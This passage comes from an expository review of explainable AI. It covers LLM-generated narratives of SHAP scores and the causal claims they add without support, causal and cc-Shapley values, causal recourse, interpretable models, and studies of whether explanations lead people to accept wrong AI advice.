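The prompt then calls for a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about why the model could have predicted this outcome. GPT-4 should focus on the largest scores and include possible interactions "that fit the story". But a SHAP table gives one score per input, with any interactions already divided among the scores, so GPT-4 has to guess which inputs interacted. A later version of the prompt, which Cedro and Martens reproduce, also includes instructions to suggest why each input had its effect and to use outside knowledge.

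The counterfactual version explains mistakes by image classifiers. In one case, a classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile. The software looks for the smallest set of regions that changes the label when blurred, and here it found a cloud. GPT-4 was then given the cloud and both labels, and had to explain in one sentence why such a cloud might be associated with missiles. It answered that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. This is a good guess, but the counterfactual would be equally true if the classifier had learned that photographs of missiles contain a lot of cloudy sky.

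Martens and colleagues used GPT-4's first response each time, with no automatic check. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) added an automatic check. Its narrator, a prompt for GPT-4o, receives the name, value and SHAP score of each leading input, a line about what the model predicts, and a few sample texts in the style the user wants. For a house whose living space is 2,090 square feet and has a SHAP score of 16,382, the narrator typically writes that the space "increases the predicted house price by about $16,400".

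A second prompt, the grader, scores each text on four points:

- *accuracy*: whether the values and directions match the SHAP scores
- *completeness*: whether any inputs, values or directions are missing
- *fluency*: how closely the style matches the samples
- *conciseness*: the number of words per input, which ordinary code counts

Software can hide a text that scores badly and show the usual chart instead. On 50 test texts, the grader's accuracy grades agreed with human grades 96% of the time.

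Sample texts improved the narrator's style but made it somewhat less accurate and complete. Without samples, it scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy and completeness but only 2.5 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. With four samples, it scored between 3.7 and 3.8 on all four measures.

The grader checks the numbers but not the causal claims. Zytek and colleagues earlier suggested a grade for texts that are "accurate but misleading", but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. One of their sample texts reads "This house is cheaper because it has less above ground living space", which is a claim about the house rather than the prediction. In the two best set-ups, every text the narrator generated from samples in this style received full marks for accuracy.

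*How good is my story?* (2024) describes a more careful check. A second language model extracts the claims from a narrative, and the software compares them with the SHAP scores where it can. For assumptions that the scores can't confirm, the paper explores perplexity as a measure. But low perplexity shows only that an assumption sounds familiar, so the idea that expensive clothes lead to higher pay would probably pass easily.

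### Whether convincing stories improve understanding

In the surveys by Martens and colleagues, members of the general public found the SHAP stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists in 77.8%. Respondents answered yes or no to whether the story gave "a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction". The public saw no SHAP chart alongside the story, so the 93.2% is not evidence that stories convince people more than the bare scores do.

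Respondents wrote their own explanations of the image classifier's mistakes and compared them with GPT-4's. In 75.4% of cases they found GPT-4's at least as convincing. Martens and colleagues tested this figure against 50%, which looks too low. If respondents could choose between "mine", "GPT-4's" and "equally convincing", random answers would be "GPT-4's" or "equally convincing" two thirds of the time.

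The same survey included stories that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the counterfactual. Its story about the lighthouse gave the building's long shape as the cause and didn't mention the cloud. Respondents still found these stories at least as convincing as their own 66.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4 information about the classifier raised that figure by less than nine points, which suggests that such stories are convincing mostly for reasons that have little to do with the classifier.

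One result supports the view that a supplied story is better than an improvised one. Every story based on a counterfactual mentioned the relevant part of the image, compared with 79.7% of the stories respondents wrote themselves. Respondents took 68 seconds on average to write an explanation but only 5 seconds to judge one by GPT-4. Martens and colleagues count this as a gain in speed, but it also leaves very little time to notice that something is wrong.

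A later survey measured understanding more directly. It asked 68 people about a credit model, using stories and SHAP charts. Three questions about how the model reached its decision had objectively correct answers. The fourth asked for the respondent's own decision, which the survey counted as correct if it matched the model's.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with SHAP chart | p (one-sided) |
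| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, about the model | 83.8% | 33.8% | < .001 |
| 2, about the model | 64.7% | 48.5% | .029 |
| 3, about the model | 67.6% | 61.7% | .237 |
| 4, own decision | 44.1% | 44.1% | .500 |

This is the best evidence in favour of XAIStories, and the improvement on the first question is large. But the stories also used words instead of bars and left out the minor inputs, besides connecting the rest in a narrative. A plain sentence naming the three largest scores might have worked just as well. The survey also tested only what people understood about the model, so someone could get every question right and still believe that a higher account balance would make a careless borrower reliable.

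The data scientists were more wary than the public. Five of them pointed out that the stories depend on assumptions that may be wrong, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts". Martens and colleagues accept this limitation and add that people also make assumptions when they write a story from an explanation.

### Causal links that the scores do not contain

The main objection to narrators is that they add causes. The young woman's loan application shows how. Her largest scores were +0.13 for the amount, −0.12 for her age and −0.04 for renting, and positive scores point towards bad risk. An accurate sentence would be:

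*Her age of 22 moved the model's prediction towards good risk by 0.12, compared with its average prediction.*

One of the texts that Cedro and Martens generated from her scores instead suggests that the prediction reflects trends in which "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers". This turns two facts about a model into a claim about young renters in general, but the scores don't measure responsibility or how young renters repay their loans.

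Other narrators got the directions wrong. The table compares her scores with three of the generated texts.

| Source | Amount of €3,632 | Age 22 | Renting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP scores | towards bad risk | towards good risk | towards good risk |
| Explingo without sample texts | towards bad risk | towards bad risk | towards bad risk |
| Explingo with rules for narratives | towards bad risk | towards good risk | towards bad risk |
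| XAIStories | in her favour | a possible concern | a possible concern |

Some of these errors may come from confusion about what a positive score meant. But the errors about age and renting all match what most people would expect, which is that youth and renting count against a borrower. In this model, they counted in her favour. The narrators replaced a surprising fact with the familiar story, which is the mistake a good explanation should prevent.

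Added causes can also be subtle. In a story about a pupil whom a model expected to fail mathematics, GPT-4 wrote that the pupil's poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus". The dataset records health on a scale, and a low value moved the prediction. GPT-4 added the link between health and focus, and a teacher might well act on it.

Zytek and colleagues see such additions as a goal for future work. They would like a narrator to take the statement that a house's predicted price is higher because it was built in 1930, and explain that older houses sell for more because of their better materials and unique history. They think this could help people discover things, and it could if someone then checked the materials. Otherwise, the reader gets a general belief about a housing market based on one SHAP score.

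A causal narrative can mislead even when every link in it fits the data. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler show why in *A Model of Competing Narratives* (2020), which treats a narrative as a causal graph that people use to interpret correct statistics. Their approach applies well to the infection example, where exercise C and infection Y are independent and the marker is G = Y + C.

Suppose a narrator writes that exercise raises the marker and that a raised marker worsens the infection. Patients who exercised an amount C have an average marker of C, and patients with a marker of G have an average infection of G/2. Putting the two together gives

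expected infection after exercise C = C/2

so exercise appears harmful. Another narrator writes that exercise and the marker each affect the infection directly. Among patients with the same marker, those who exercised more have milder infections, because Y = G − C. The average marker is 0, which gives

expected infection after exercise C = 0 − C = −C

and now exercise appears to protect people. Both narrators used correct figures from the same patients, but exercise has no effect. Anyone with the full data could see that both predictions are wrong by comparing exercise with infection directly, because the average infection is 0 however much patients exercised. A reader who has only the figures in one of the stories can't make that comparison.

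In *Causal Narratives* (2022), Chad Kendall and Constantin Charles ran experiments that varied the causal story participants read while controlling the data available to them. The stories shifted beliefs and choices in the directions that the theory predicted. Controlling the data let the researchers attribute these shifts to the causal interpretation, whereas in most research on persuasive stories, a story often brings new facts with it.

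Kai Barron and Tilman Fries found in *Narrative Persuasion* (2023) that a narrative is more persuasive when it fits the facts people can see. None of these experiments used explanations of AI predictions, but if the result carries over to them, a grader that ensures all the numbers are right will also make any unsupported causal claims in the text more believable.

### The same causal facts as a story and as plain text

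XAIStories puts the scores into prose and adds reasons for them, so it changes both form and content. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a September online experiment. They started with two causal graphs they had drawn up and reviewed for teaching, one about private tutoring and the other about interest rates. Their software recorded every causal link and number in a list and generated two texts from it. One states the relationships directly, while the other gives the same facts through a fictional character with a practical goal. Their lengths differ by less than 10%.

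The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to read either a direct text or a story. Both groups saw the same graphs and numbers and answered the same six questions, such as whether controlling for self-study would remove part of tutoring's effect on test scores. Readers of the direct text answered 87.9% of the questions correctly and readers of the story 91.5%, a difference of about a fifth of a question per person.

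The evidence for this small difference depends on the analysis. The analysis Deng and colleagues had chosen as their main test found no reliable effect (p = .572), and its range of uncertainty ran from a large disadvantage for the story to a very large advantage. A second analysis, which estimates the average effect across people, found a statistically significant advantage for the story (p = .042), but a simple comparison of total scores did not (p = .211). The questions were also too easy for the scores to distinguish the groups well, since about three quarters of the participants answered all six correctly.

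The story did best on two questions about total effects, such as the one about self-study. In the second analysis, accuracy on these questions was about 9 percentage points higher with the story. This makes sense because a story presents events in order, which reminds readers of the steps between tutoring and the test. The result needs replication because it comes from only two questions.

Readers of the story felt more present in the situation (5.8 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't find it significantly more vivid or trust it more. In a separate study with 24 people who could switch freely between the graph and both texts, 20 used the direct text to check details such as whether an effect was positive or negative. Nearly all used the story to understand unfamiliar processes, or saw its value for that. One participant learned from the story why rice plants with a larger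 leaf area are more likely to fall over. Seven complained that the characters and plot were distracting.

Presenting the same causal facts as a story seems to help only a little, at least with easy questions. Both groups in the experiment had those facts, so it can't show how much the facts themselves helped. It also didn't test stories about SHAP scores. Deng and colleagues could check their stories for unsupported causal claims because they had the causal graph before they generated the text, whereas graders of SHAP narratives have only the scores to compare a story with.

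## The view that explanations should be built on causal and domain knowledge

Some researchers conclude that if people will read explanations causally anyway, the tools that produce them should start from what is known about the causes from experts, experiments or established science. Deng and colleagues had a reviewed causal graph before they generated any text, whereas software that narrates SHAP scores has nothing to check its causal claims against.

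Martin and Haufe reached this view through the mathematics of Shapley values. They could dismiss the idea that a large breakfast protects against diabetes only because they already knew how food affects blood glucose, and they want the calculation to include that knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* adds the psychological reason that people tend to explain events by their causes.

Developers can put causal knowledge in three places:

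- in the calculation, as a causal graph that changes the scores or the recommended actions
- in the search for counterfactuals, as limits on which changes count as possible
- in the display, as domain context beside an unchanged explanation

Adding context to the display is the easiest option. For example, a hospital could print a note under a blood marker's score saying that infection raises the marker and that lowering the marker doesn't treat the infection. But the note doesn't change the score. If the chart gives exercise a score of −1 and the note says exercise has no effect on infection, readers have to work out for themselves how both can be true.

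A note about medicine also can't show readers what the model has learned. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research hub on healthcare AI, describes a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician will naturally think that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure. A note could confirm that sepsis lowers blood pressure, but not that the model relies on blood pressure for that reason.

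The word "causal" can be misleading here. CHAI calls the image tool ReX causal because it finds the parts of an image that are enough to make the model give its classification. That is a causal claim about software, whereas the graphs in this proposal describe the world.

### Causal Shapley values

In the infection example, infection Y and exercise C each raise a blood marker, G = Y + C, and the model computes G − C. A patient with G = 3 and C = 1 gets a score of 2. To divide up this score, *Causal Shapley Values* defines the expected score for a set S of known inputs as

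v(S) = E[ f | do(inputs in S = their values) ]

Janzing and colleagues also used do(), but for them it meant entering a number into the program, which leaves the other inputs alone. Here it means changing the patient, so the other inputs may change too. There are four cases:

1. With neither input set, the expected score is the average, 0.
2. Under do(G = 3), something fixes the marker at 3 from outside. This doesn't change how much patients exercised, which is 0 on average, so the expected score is 3 − 0 = 3.
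3. Under do(C = 1), patients exercise one unit, which raises their average marker to 1. The expected score is 1 − 1 = 0.
4. With both set, the score is 3 − 1 = 2.

Averaging each input's effect over the two orders gives

G = ½(3 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.5

C = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 3) = −0.5

The marginal scores were 3 and −1, so using the graph halves the apparent benefit of exercise. The paper explains this kind of difference by splitting each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect of exercise is −1 because the model subtracts it. Exercise also raises the marker, which raises the output by 1, but only in the order where exercise comes first, because in the other order the marker is already fixed. The indirect effect therefore averages 0.5, and the total is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

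Even though the graph is correct, a causal reading of these scores still leads to the false conclusions that exercise gives some protection and that the marker makes the infection worse. The method divides up the model's score, and the formula does not include the infection itself. Martin and Haufe found the same problem when they computed causal Shapley values for their diabetes example, where large breakfasts still got negative scores.

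Causal Shapley values are more useful when the inputs affect one another and the reader wants to know how changing one would affect the prediction, including through the other inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* applies them to a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., which predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012 and 6,241 for December 3. Both days were about 13°C. The marginal scores explained the two predictions in much the same way, mostly by temperature. The causal scores also attributed part of the predictions to the season, and they differed between the days because 13°C is cool for October and mild for December.

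The December explanation sounds more like something a person would say, but the paper didn't test this on people and calls for user studies. The explanation is also less faithful to the model. If a model uses temperature and ignores the season, the season still gets a nonzero causal Shapley value, because it affects temperature. Janzing and colleagues would count any such score for an unused input as an error. Anyone checking what the program does should agree with them, but the causal score is useful for asking how the forecast would differ in another season.

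### What cc-Shapley changes

*cc-Shapley* (for "causal context") differs from causal Shapley values in two ways. It explains the outcome Y instead of the model's score. It also intervenes only on the other inputs, the context, and merely observes the input it is scoring. The importance of an input X in a context S is

E[ Y | X, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

and the cc-Shapley value averages this over contexts with the usual Shapley weights.

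In the empty context, knowing that a patient exercised gives no information about infection, so the importance of exercise is 0. In the context do(G = 3), we fix the marker from outside, so it no longer depends on infection or exercise. This removes the collider bias. Infection and exercise stay independent, so the importance is again 0, and exercise scores 0 overall.

For the marker, an empty context gives 1.5, which is the average infection of patients with a marker of 3. With do(C = 1), we know exactly how much of the marker comes from exercise, so the infection must be 2, compared with an average of 0. The marker's score is therefore ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.75.

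Other researchers have also combined Shapley values with causal knowledge. *Asymmetric* Shapley values reveal the inputs only in causal order, here exercise before the marker. *do-Shapley* explains the outcome, as cc-Shapley does, but intervenes on every input, including the one it is scoring. The table compares the results for the same patient.

| Method | Marker G | Exercise C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
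| Marginal | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Causal | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Asymmetric | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cc-Shapley values don't add up to 2. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating the scored input differently from its context removes the bias. But the marker's 1.75 is still an association, and a patient who took it as a reason to lower the marker would be as wrong as before. Only the do-Shapley values are safe to read causally, and they correctly imply that changing either input would do nothing for the infection. Martin and Haufe see such zeros as a drawback because the marker is informative about the disease. Their objection is fair when a doctor is making a diagnosis, but not when a patient is looking for a treatment.

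The cc-Shapley method does not remove confounding either. In the office example, seniority raises pay and also gets people a windowsill for plants. If both seniority and plants are inputs, owning a plant is associated with pay £4,500 above average when considered alone, but with no extra pay once seniority is fixed. A senior plant owner's plant therefore gets a cc-Shapley value of £2,250, even though the graph is complete and correct and plants have no effect on pay.

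cc-Shapley does help when a genuine cause has a score with the wrong sign. In simulated patients, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index (BMI) look protective against diabetes, because blood glucose and average blood sugar are effects of both BMI and the disease. With cc-Shapley, a high BMI counted towards diabetes.

Asymmetric values look even better in the table because they give exercise nothing and still add up to 2, but they are sensitive to the assumed causal graph. *Causal Shapley Values* describes a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input normally scores ¼. Adding an arrow from the first input to the second, even one with zero strength, changes the asymmetric scores to 0 and ½.

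cc-Shapley needs two trained models for each input in each context, and the number of contexts doubles with every added input. It also assumes that a variable means the same thing in every case. The same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and a wire in the next, so the method can't simply replace saliency maps.

### Causal recourse

People who have been refused a loan usually care less about how much each feature contributed to their score than about what to do next. *Recourse* means the actions a person can take to get a better decision from a model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that people can learn from a counterfactual what would have to be different for the decision to change, but not how to bring those differences about.

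Suppose a bank approves a loan when salary plus savings reaches 60 (in thousands of pounds). An applicant earns 30 and has 15 in savings. An ordinary counterfactual that changes only the salary gives a target of 45, because 45 + 15 = 60. But if people's savings are half of their salary, a rise in salary also raises savings. Causal recourse takes this into account in three steps:

1. *Abduction* works out what is particular to this applicant. Half of the salary is 15, which is exactly what the applicant has saved, so the personal remainder is 0.
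2. *Action* replaces the current salary with a new value s.
3. *Prediction* recalculates whatever depends on salary. Savings become s/2 + 0.

The total is now 1.5 × s, which reaches 60 at a salary of 40 and savings of 20. Another applicant with the same starting salary but savings of 18 has a personal remainder of 3 and needs a salary of 38. The method picks the action that leads to approval and takes the person the least effort.

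Ignoring the causal link makes the advice in this example too demanding, but it can also make advice fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine a team that moves its rice field uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude. The air gets about 1°C colder for every 100 metres climbed, so the predicted yield may not rise. They prove that following a counterfactual directly is guaranteed to produce the promised result only if the inputs changed don't affect any other inputs.

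They also tested the method on German credit data. A model had classified a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 as a risky customer. The ordinary counterfactual recommendation was to wait six years. Causal recourse recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 such applicants, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another.

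These percentages are weak evidence about real borrowers. The researchers estimated the causal links by fitting straight lines to the data, then used those same links to calculate what each action would achieve. They prove that the causal method can't do worse under that arrangement, so the experiment could show only how large its advantage was. They measured the effort an action takes by adding up the changes in each input, relative to its range, and few people would weigh a year of waiting that way.

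### Limits on possible changes

Before causal recourse, developers tried to make counterfactuals more useful by ruling out impossible changes, such as a lower age. A causal graph makes these limits more precise. Karimi and colleagues distinguish inputs that nothing can change, such as race, from inputs that people can change directly, such as a bank balance. A credit score is in neither group, because people can change it only indirectly, such as by saving more. Limits can also depend on other inputs. For example, a patient may be able to have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control.

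Such limits prevent absurd advice but do little to stop people from reading the explanation causally. Getting an office plant is cheap, legal and entirely within Tom's power, so it would pass every test of this kind. Passing shows that a person can make a change, but judging whether the change would help requires knowing what affects pay.

### Improving the outcome

Causal recourse accounts for the causal links between inputs but not those between the inputs and the real outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) therefore distinguishes *acceptance*, a better decision from the model, from *improvement*, a better state of the world. In its example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Someone with a cough could take cough drops and get in, but would be just as infectious.

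The same gap appears in the infection example. Causal recourse would correctly drop exercise from its recommendations, because exercising more also raises the marker and leaves the score unchanged. But it would still recommend a drug that lowers the marker, which would improve the score without treating the infection.

The loan example has this problem too. Karimi and colleagues mention that an applicant could increase a bank balance by borrowing from family. This would probably get the loan approved, but the applicant would then owe money to two lenders, which is unlikely to improve the chance of repayment.

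König and colleagues replace the target. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P( Y after the action is favourable | do(a), the person's current data ) ≥ γ

where γ is the confidence the person wants, such as 90%. Only actions on causes of Y can qualify. For the patient with the infection, neither the marker nor exercise is a cause, so the method would recommend nothing. This is disappointing but correct.

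The estimate fits a person more closely when the developers know the equations behind the graph, because they can then use all of the person's data. If they know only the graph, they have to average over people who match on whatever the action doesn't affect. In that case, when estimating what vaccination would do for a visitor, they could use the visitor's postcode but not their current cough, because vaccination affects symptoms.

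Improvement doesn't guarantee acceptance, since the model's prediction may not reflect it. König and colleagues would still recommend helpful actions, and they propose a second predictor that uses the causal knowledge to assess people after they have acted. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, their method led to both improvement and acceptance, given correct causal knowledge.

The best argument for this view is that advice stays valid for longer if following it makes applicants more likely to repay, because any accurate model will then score them higher. If a bank recommends an action that doesn't improve repayment and guarantees a loan to anyone who takes it, the bank commits itself to bad decisions. If it gives no guarantee, applicants may take the action and then find that the bank has updated its model. The bank could instead stop using inputs that are easy to manipulate,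 but these often predict repayment well, so its model would become less accurate.

The argument assumes that the model's purpose is legitimate. König and colleagues concede in a footnote that gaming a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable. Someone wrongly refused a loan also has no need to improve.

### When the graph is unknown, wrong or disputed

This approach depends on knowing the causes, and Karimi and colleagues admit that people rarely know the true causal model. They reply that anyone who recommends actions has this problem, because a counterfactual that changes one input and leaves the rest alone assumes a causal graph with no arrows between inputs, which nobody has checked either. This is a good reply to people who give advice without a causal graph, but it doesn't apply to people who use counterfactuals only to describe the predictive model, because a description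 doesn't require that assumption.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, construct two sets of equations that share the same graph and give the same predictions for every observation and every possible experiment. The two sets still give different answers about what would have happened if one particular person had acted differently. A third variable would have been 0 under one set and could have been any chosen whole number under the other. No amount of data can show which set is right, so in general recourse can be guaranteed only if we know the true equations or if the changed inputs affect no others.

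In the loan example, suppose the applicant saves only 40% of any extra income instead of half. A salary of 40 then brings savings to 19 and the total to 59, so the bank refuses again. The ordinary counterfactual is safer advice here, because a salary of 45 is enough as long as savings don't fall.

Karimi and colleagues respond by replacing the guarantee with a probability. One of their methods considers many possible equations, weighted by how well they fit the data, and asks for

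expected approval score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of that score

where 0.5 is the bank's threshold and a larger γ makes the advice more cautious. Someone unsure whether the applicant saves 40% or 50% of extra income would recommend a salary of about 41. The other method looks at the average effect of an action on similar people. But both still require the graph, and if an arrow points the wrong way, neither will express any doubt about it.

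Data can sometimes expose a wrong graph. The patients' records, for example, would contradict the story that exercise worsens the infection by raising the marker. But *Causal Shapley Values* gives four graphs that fit the same input data equally well and lead to different scores. Algorithms that infer graphs from data need special conditions. Martin and Haufe used one successfully on 3,000 simulated systems, but they had built those systems with the linear relationships and non-normal noise that the algorithm requires.

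Experts can disagree about the causal graph even for a familiar subject. Obesity and sleep apnoea often occur together, either because each makes the other worse or because a shared genetic predisposition leads to both. Suppose a model predicts how long people sleep from sleep apnoea alone. Under the first account, obesity gets a causal Shapley value because it contributes to sleep apnoea. Under the second, it gets 0. Two hospitals that use the same model but assume different graphs would therefore give different explanations to a patient wondering whether to lose weight.

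One reply is to ask experts for less causal knowledge. Causal Shapley values can work with a partial order, such as "season comes before weather", though developers must still decide what links the inputs within each group. Cheng and colleagues ask experts only whether each input is an effect of the outcome, so 20 inputs require 20 judgements, compared with about 200 for a full graph. They expect experts to know this very well, which is probably true for examples like a salary and a penthouse. Low blood pressure is harder to classify, because sepsis causes it and it can then cause further harm.

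If the causal graph is still disputed, a developer can calculate the explanation under each graph and show both results. The dispute matters to the person receiving the advice only if the graphs lead to different advice, and in that case the person should know before acting on it.

### Explanations that match what experts believe

A more serious danger is that experts will approve of an explanation because it agrees with them. CHAI describes a brain-cancer classifier that gave correct answers for two scans. ReX highlighted roughly the area of the tumour in one scan, but the eyeball in the other. Doctors could see that something was wrong because the second explanation made no medical sense. Such failures have led developers to remove eyes and skulls from brain images before training.

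If the developers had built medical knowledge into the tool and allowed it to highlight only brain tissue, the second picture would have shown a plausible patch of brain while the classifier still used the eyeball. Choosing an explanation method by asking doctors which pictures look right could have the same result.

cc-Shapley would hide some faults for a different reason, which is that it doesn't look at the model in use. It assumes the best possible predictor. If the hospital's program had a mistake in it and computed G − 2C, our patient would get a score of 1 instead of 2. The marginal scores would be 3 and −2, and the −2 might make someone look at the formula. The cc-Shapley values would stay at 1.75 and 0. Martin and Haufe say that their approach simplifies matters by ignoring aspects specific to the model, and they praise several of their results for matching intuition. For learning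 about diabetes, that is reasonable. For finding a bug, it is the wrong tool.

Cheng and colleagues suggest letting experts choose between equally accurate models. This sounds similar but is easier to defend, because the experts' beliefs help to choose the model and the explanations still describe each model as it is.

Agreement with experts is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, reports that the explanations from a breast-mass classifier aligned with a radiologist's viewpoint. Both a faithful explanation of a good model and an unfaithful explanation of a bad one would show this agreement. Telling them apart requires testing the model on altered images, such as ones with the monitoring wire painted out.

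König and colleagues offer the best solution, which is to give different explanations for different purposes. People who want to contest a decision need to know the model's actual reasons, even if they are strange. People who want to act need to know what affects the outcome, and the model's reasons may be irrelevant to them. A bank could give a refused applicant both explanations, labeled separately. A tool becomes misleading when it adjusts its account of the model to fit the world and then presents the result as what the model did.

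### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers making models for important decisions should build ones that people can understand without a separate explanation, rather than try to repair explanations of opaque models. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself.

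Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret. Rudin denies there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for tabular data with meaningful inputs.

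Interpretable design explains less when the input is an image. The classifier that Carloni studied compares parts of a mammogram with typical parts it learned in training. This shows which parts matched, but a reader still has to guess whether they matched in shape, brightness or texture.

Where Rudin's proposal works, it removes any doubt about what the model computes, which would have made the mistake in G − 2C obvious. But it doesn't prevent the causal reading. The correct infection model, G − C, is already fully interpretable, and a reader who sees that it subtracts exercise could still conclude that exercise protects against infection. The rule list has the same problem. Nobody would think that a young man could avoid arrest by turning 21 sooner, but the mistake is harder to notice with other inputs.

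Rudin also allows interpretable models to include domain knowledge, for example a rule that a prediction may only rise with a certain input. This puts the experts' beliefs into the model itself, so the explanation has nothing to hide. Whether it is wise depends on what the beliefs are about. Suppose doctors, who know that exercise doesn't prevent this infection, insist that more exercise must never lower the predicted severity. The best linear model that obeys them is

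f = G / 2

which ignores exercise altogether. No one could now misread exercise as protective. But our patient's predicted severity drops from 2, the true value, to 1.5, and a model that never made a mistake now has a typical error of about 0.7, compared with 1 for a model that gives everyone the average. The doctors were right that exercise doesn't protect people, but the minus sign in G − C never implied that it did.

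## Whether explanations lead people to accept wrong AI advice

People can accept wrong AI advice without holding any false belief about causes, so claims about overreliance need separate evidence. Many studies measure how much people say they trust the system, rather than overreliance or causal beliefs.

### Trust and acceptance

In one survey, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. According to UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, explanations raised confidence in the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 or 4.33, depending on the explanation.

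These changes are large, but they don't show whether the explanations did any harm, because giving up an appeal is a mistake only if the imaginary ruling was wrong. Otherwise, it saves people a pointless appeal.

Researchers in Australia studied how 1,107 delivery riders react when an AI system fines them for a late delivery. Dong-Ilbo's *AI 설명 많고 복잡하면 수용도 낮고 거부감 높아* (2026) reports that riders accepted the decision more readily when a counterfactual explanation pointed out that they could have avoided the fine by taking only orders they could deliver on time. Details of the rider's own delivery also increased acceptance. Riders who got both were less accepting, which the researchers attribute to mental overload. The four versions in the study differed only in the explanation, so the results can't show whether riders became better at telling fair fines from unfair ones.

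People miss a system's errors when they trust it too much and ignore its correct recommendations when they trust it too little. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) therefore want explanations to produce the right amount of trust rather than as much as possible.

### How researchers measure overreliance

To measure overreliance, researchers need cases where they know the right answer and the AI's advice is sometimes wrong. The table shows the four possible results, with made-up numbers for 100 decisions between two options. The first number in each cell is for people who see only the advice, and the second is for people who also see an explanation.

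| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right (70 cases) | appropriate reliance: 56, then 63 | underreliance: 14, then 7 |
| Advice is wrong (30 cases) | overreliance: 15, then 18 | justified override: 15, then 12 |

People who see only the advice make 56 + 15 = 71 correct decisions, and those who also see the explanation make 63 + 12 = 75. The explanation makes people more accurate overall but also more likely to accept wrong advice.

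In general, for decisions with two options,

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the share of advice that is right, r is the share of right advice that people accept, and w is the share of wrong advice that they accept. If an explanation raises r and w by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2a − 1) × d. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percentage points. With an AI that is right only half the time, the change would be zero. How an explanation affects accuracy therefore depends partly on how often the researchers made the AI wrong.

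Agreeing with the AI also isn't the same as relying on it, because people might have reached the same answer alone. Researchers can separate the two by including a group that gets no advice, or by letting people answer first, showing them the advice, and counting how often they switch. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, point out that the second procedure was introduced to make people think harder, so it may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

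### Helpful highlights and wrong answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested explanations on reading questions whose answers are phrases in a passage. First, 40 people produced 156 explanations, either by highlighting words or by writing. Another 136 people then saw an AI system's answers with human explanations, machine explanations or none. The machine explanations were texts by ChatGPT and saliency maps from integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an answer's score back through the network one layer at a time. The AI was right half the time by design.

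Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones. The human highlights overlapped little with the machine ones and didn't record what the model had computed, so participants were apparently rating how plausible the highlights were. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compare the highlighted words with their own idea of what is relevant, and warn of an *explanation confirmation bias*.

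It is less clear whether this made people's answers worse. Performance did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, but participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally performed better. The integrated gradients maps got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw them scored highest. Two control groups without explanations also did better than the groups shown human highlights, LRP maps or ChatGPT's texts.

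Pafla and colleagues conclude that helpful explanations can lower performance when they support wrong answers. This is plausible, but distrust and performance could also be correlated because good readers notice that many of the AI's answers are wrong and then trust it less. The 50% error rate matters too, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. The correct answer was in the passage, so people who read carefully lost little by ignoring the AI. Distrust would do more harm with a more accurate AI or a harder task.

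Participants also responded to the errors, rating explanations of correct answers as better, more helpful and less mentally demanding than explanations of wrong ones.

### Persuasive explanations by a language model

If convincing explanations lead people to accept wrong advice, more persuasive explanations should lead to more mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 320 people. Half predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold, and the other half whether a pupil would pass a course.

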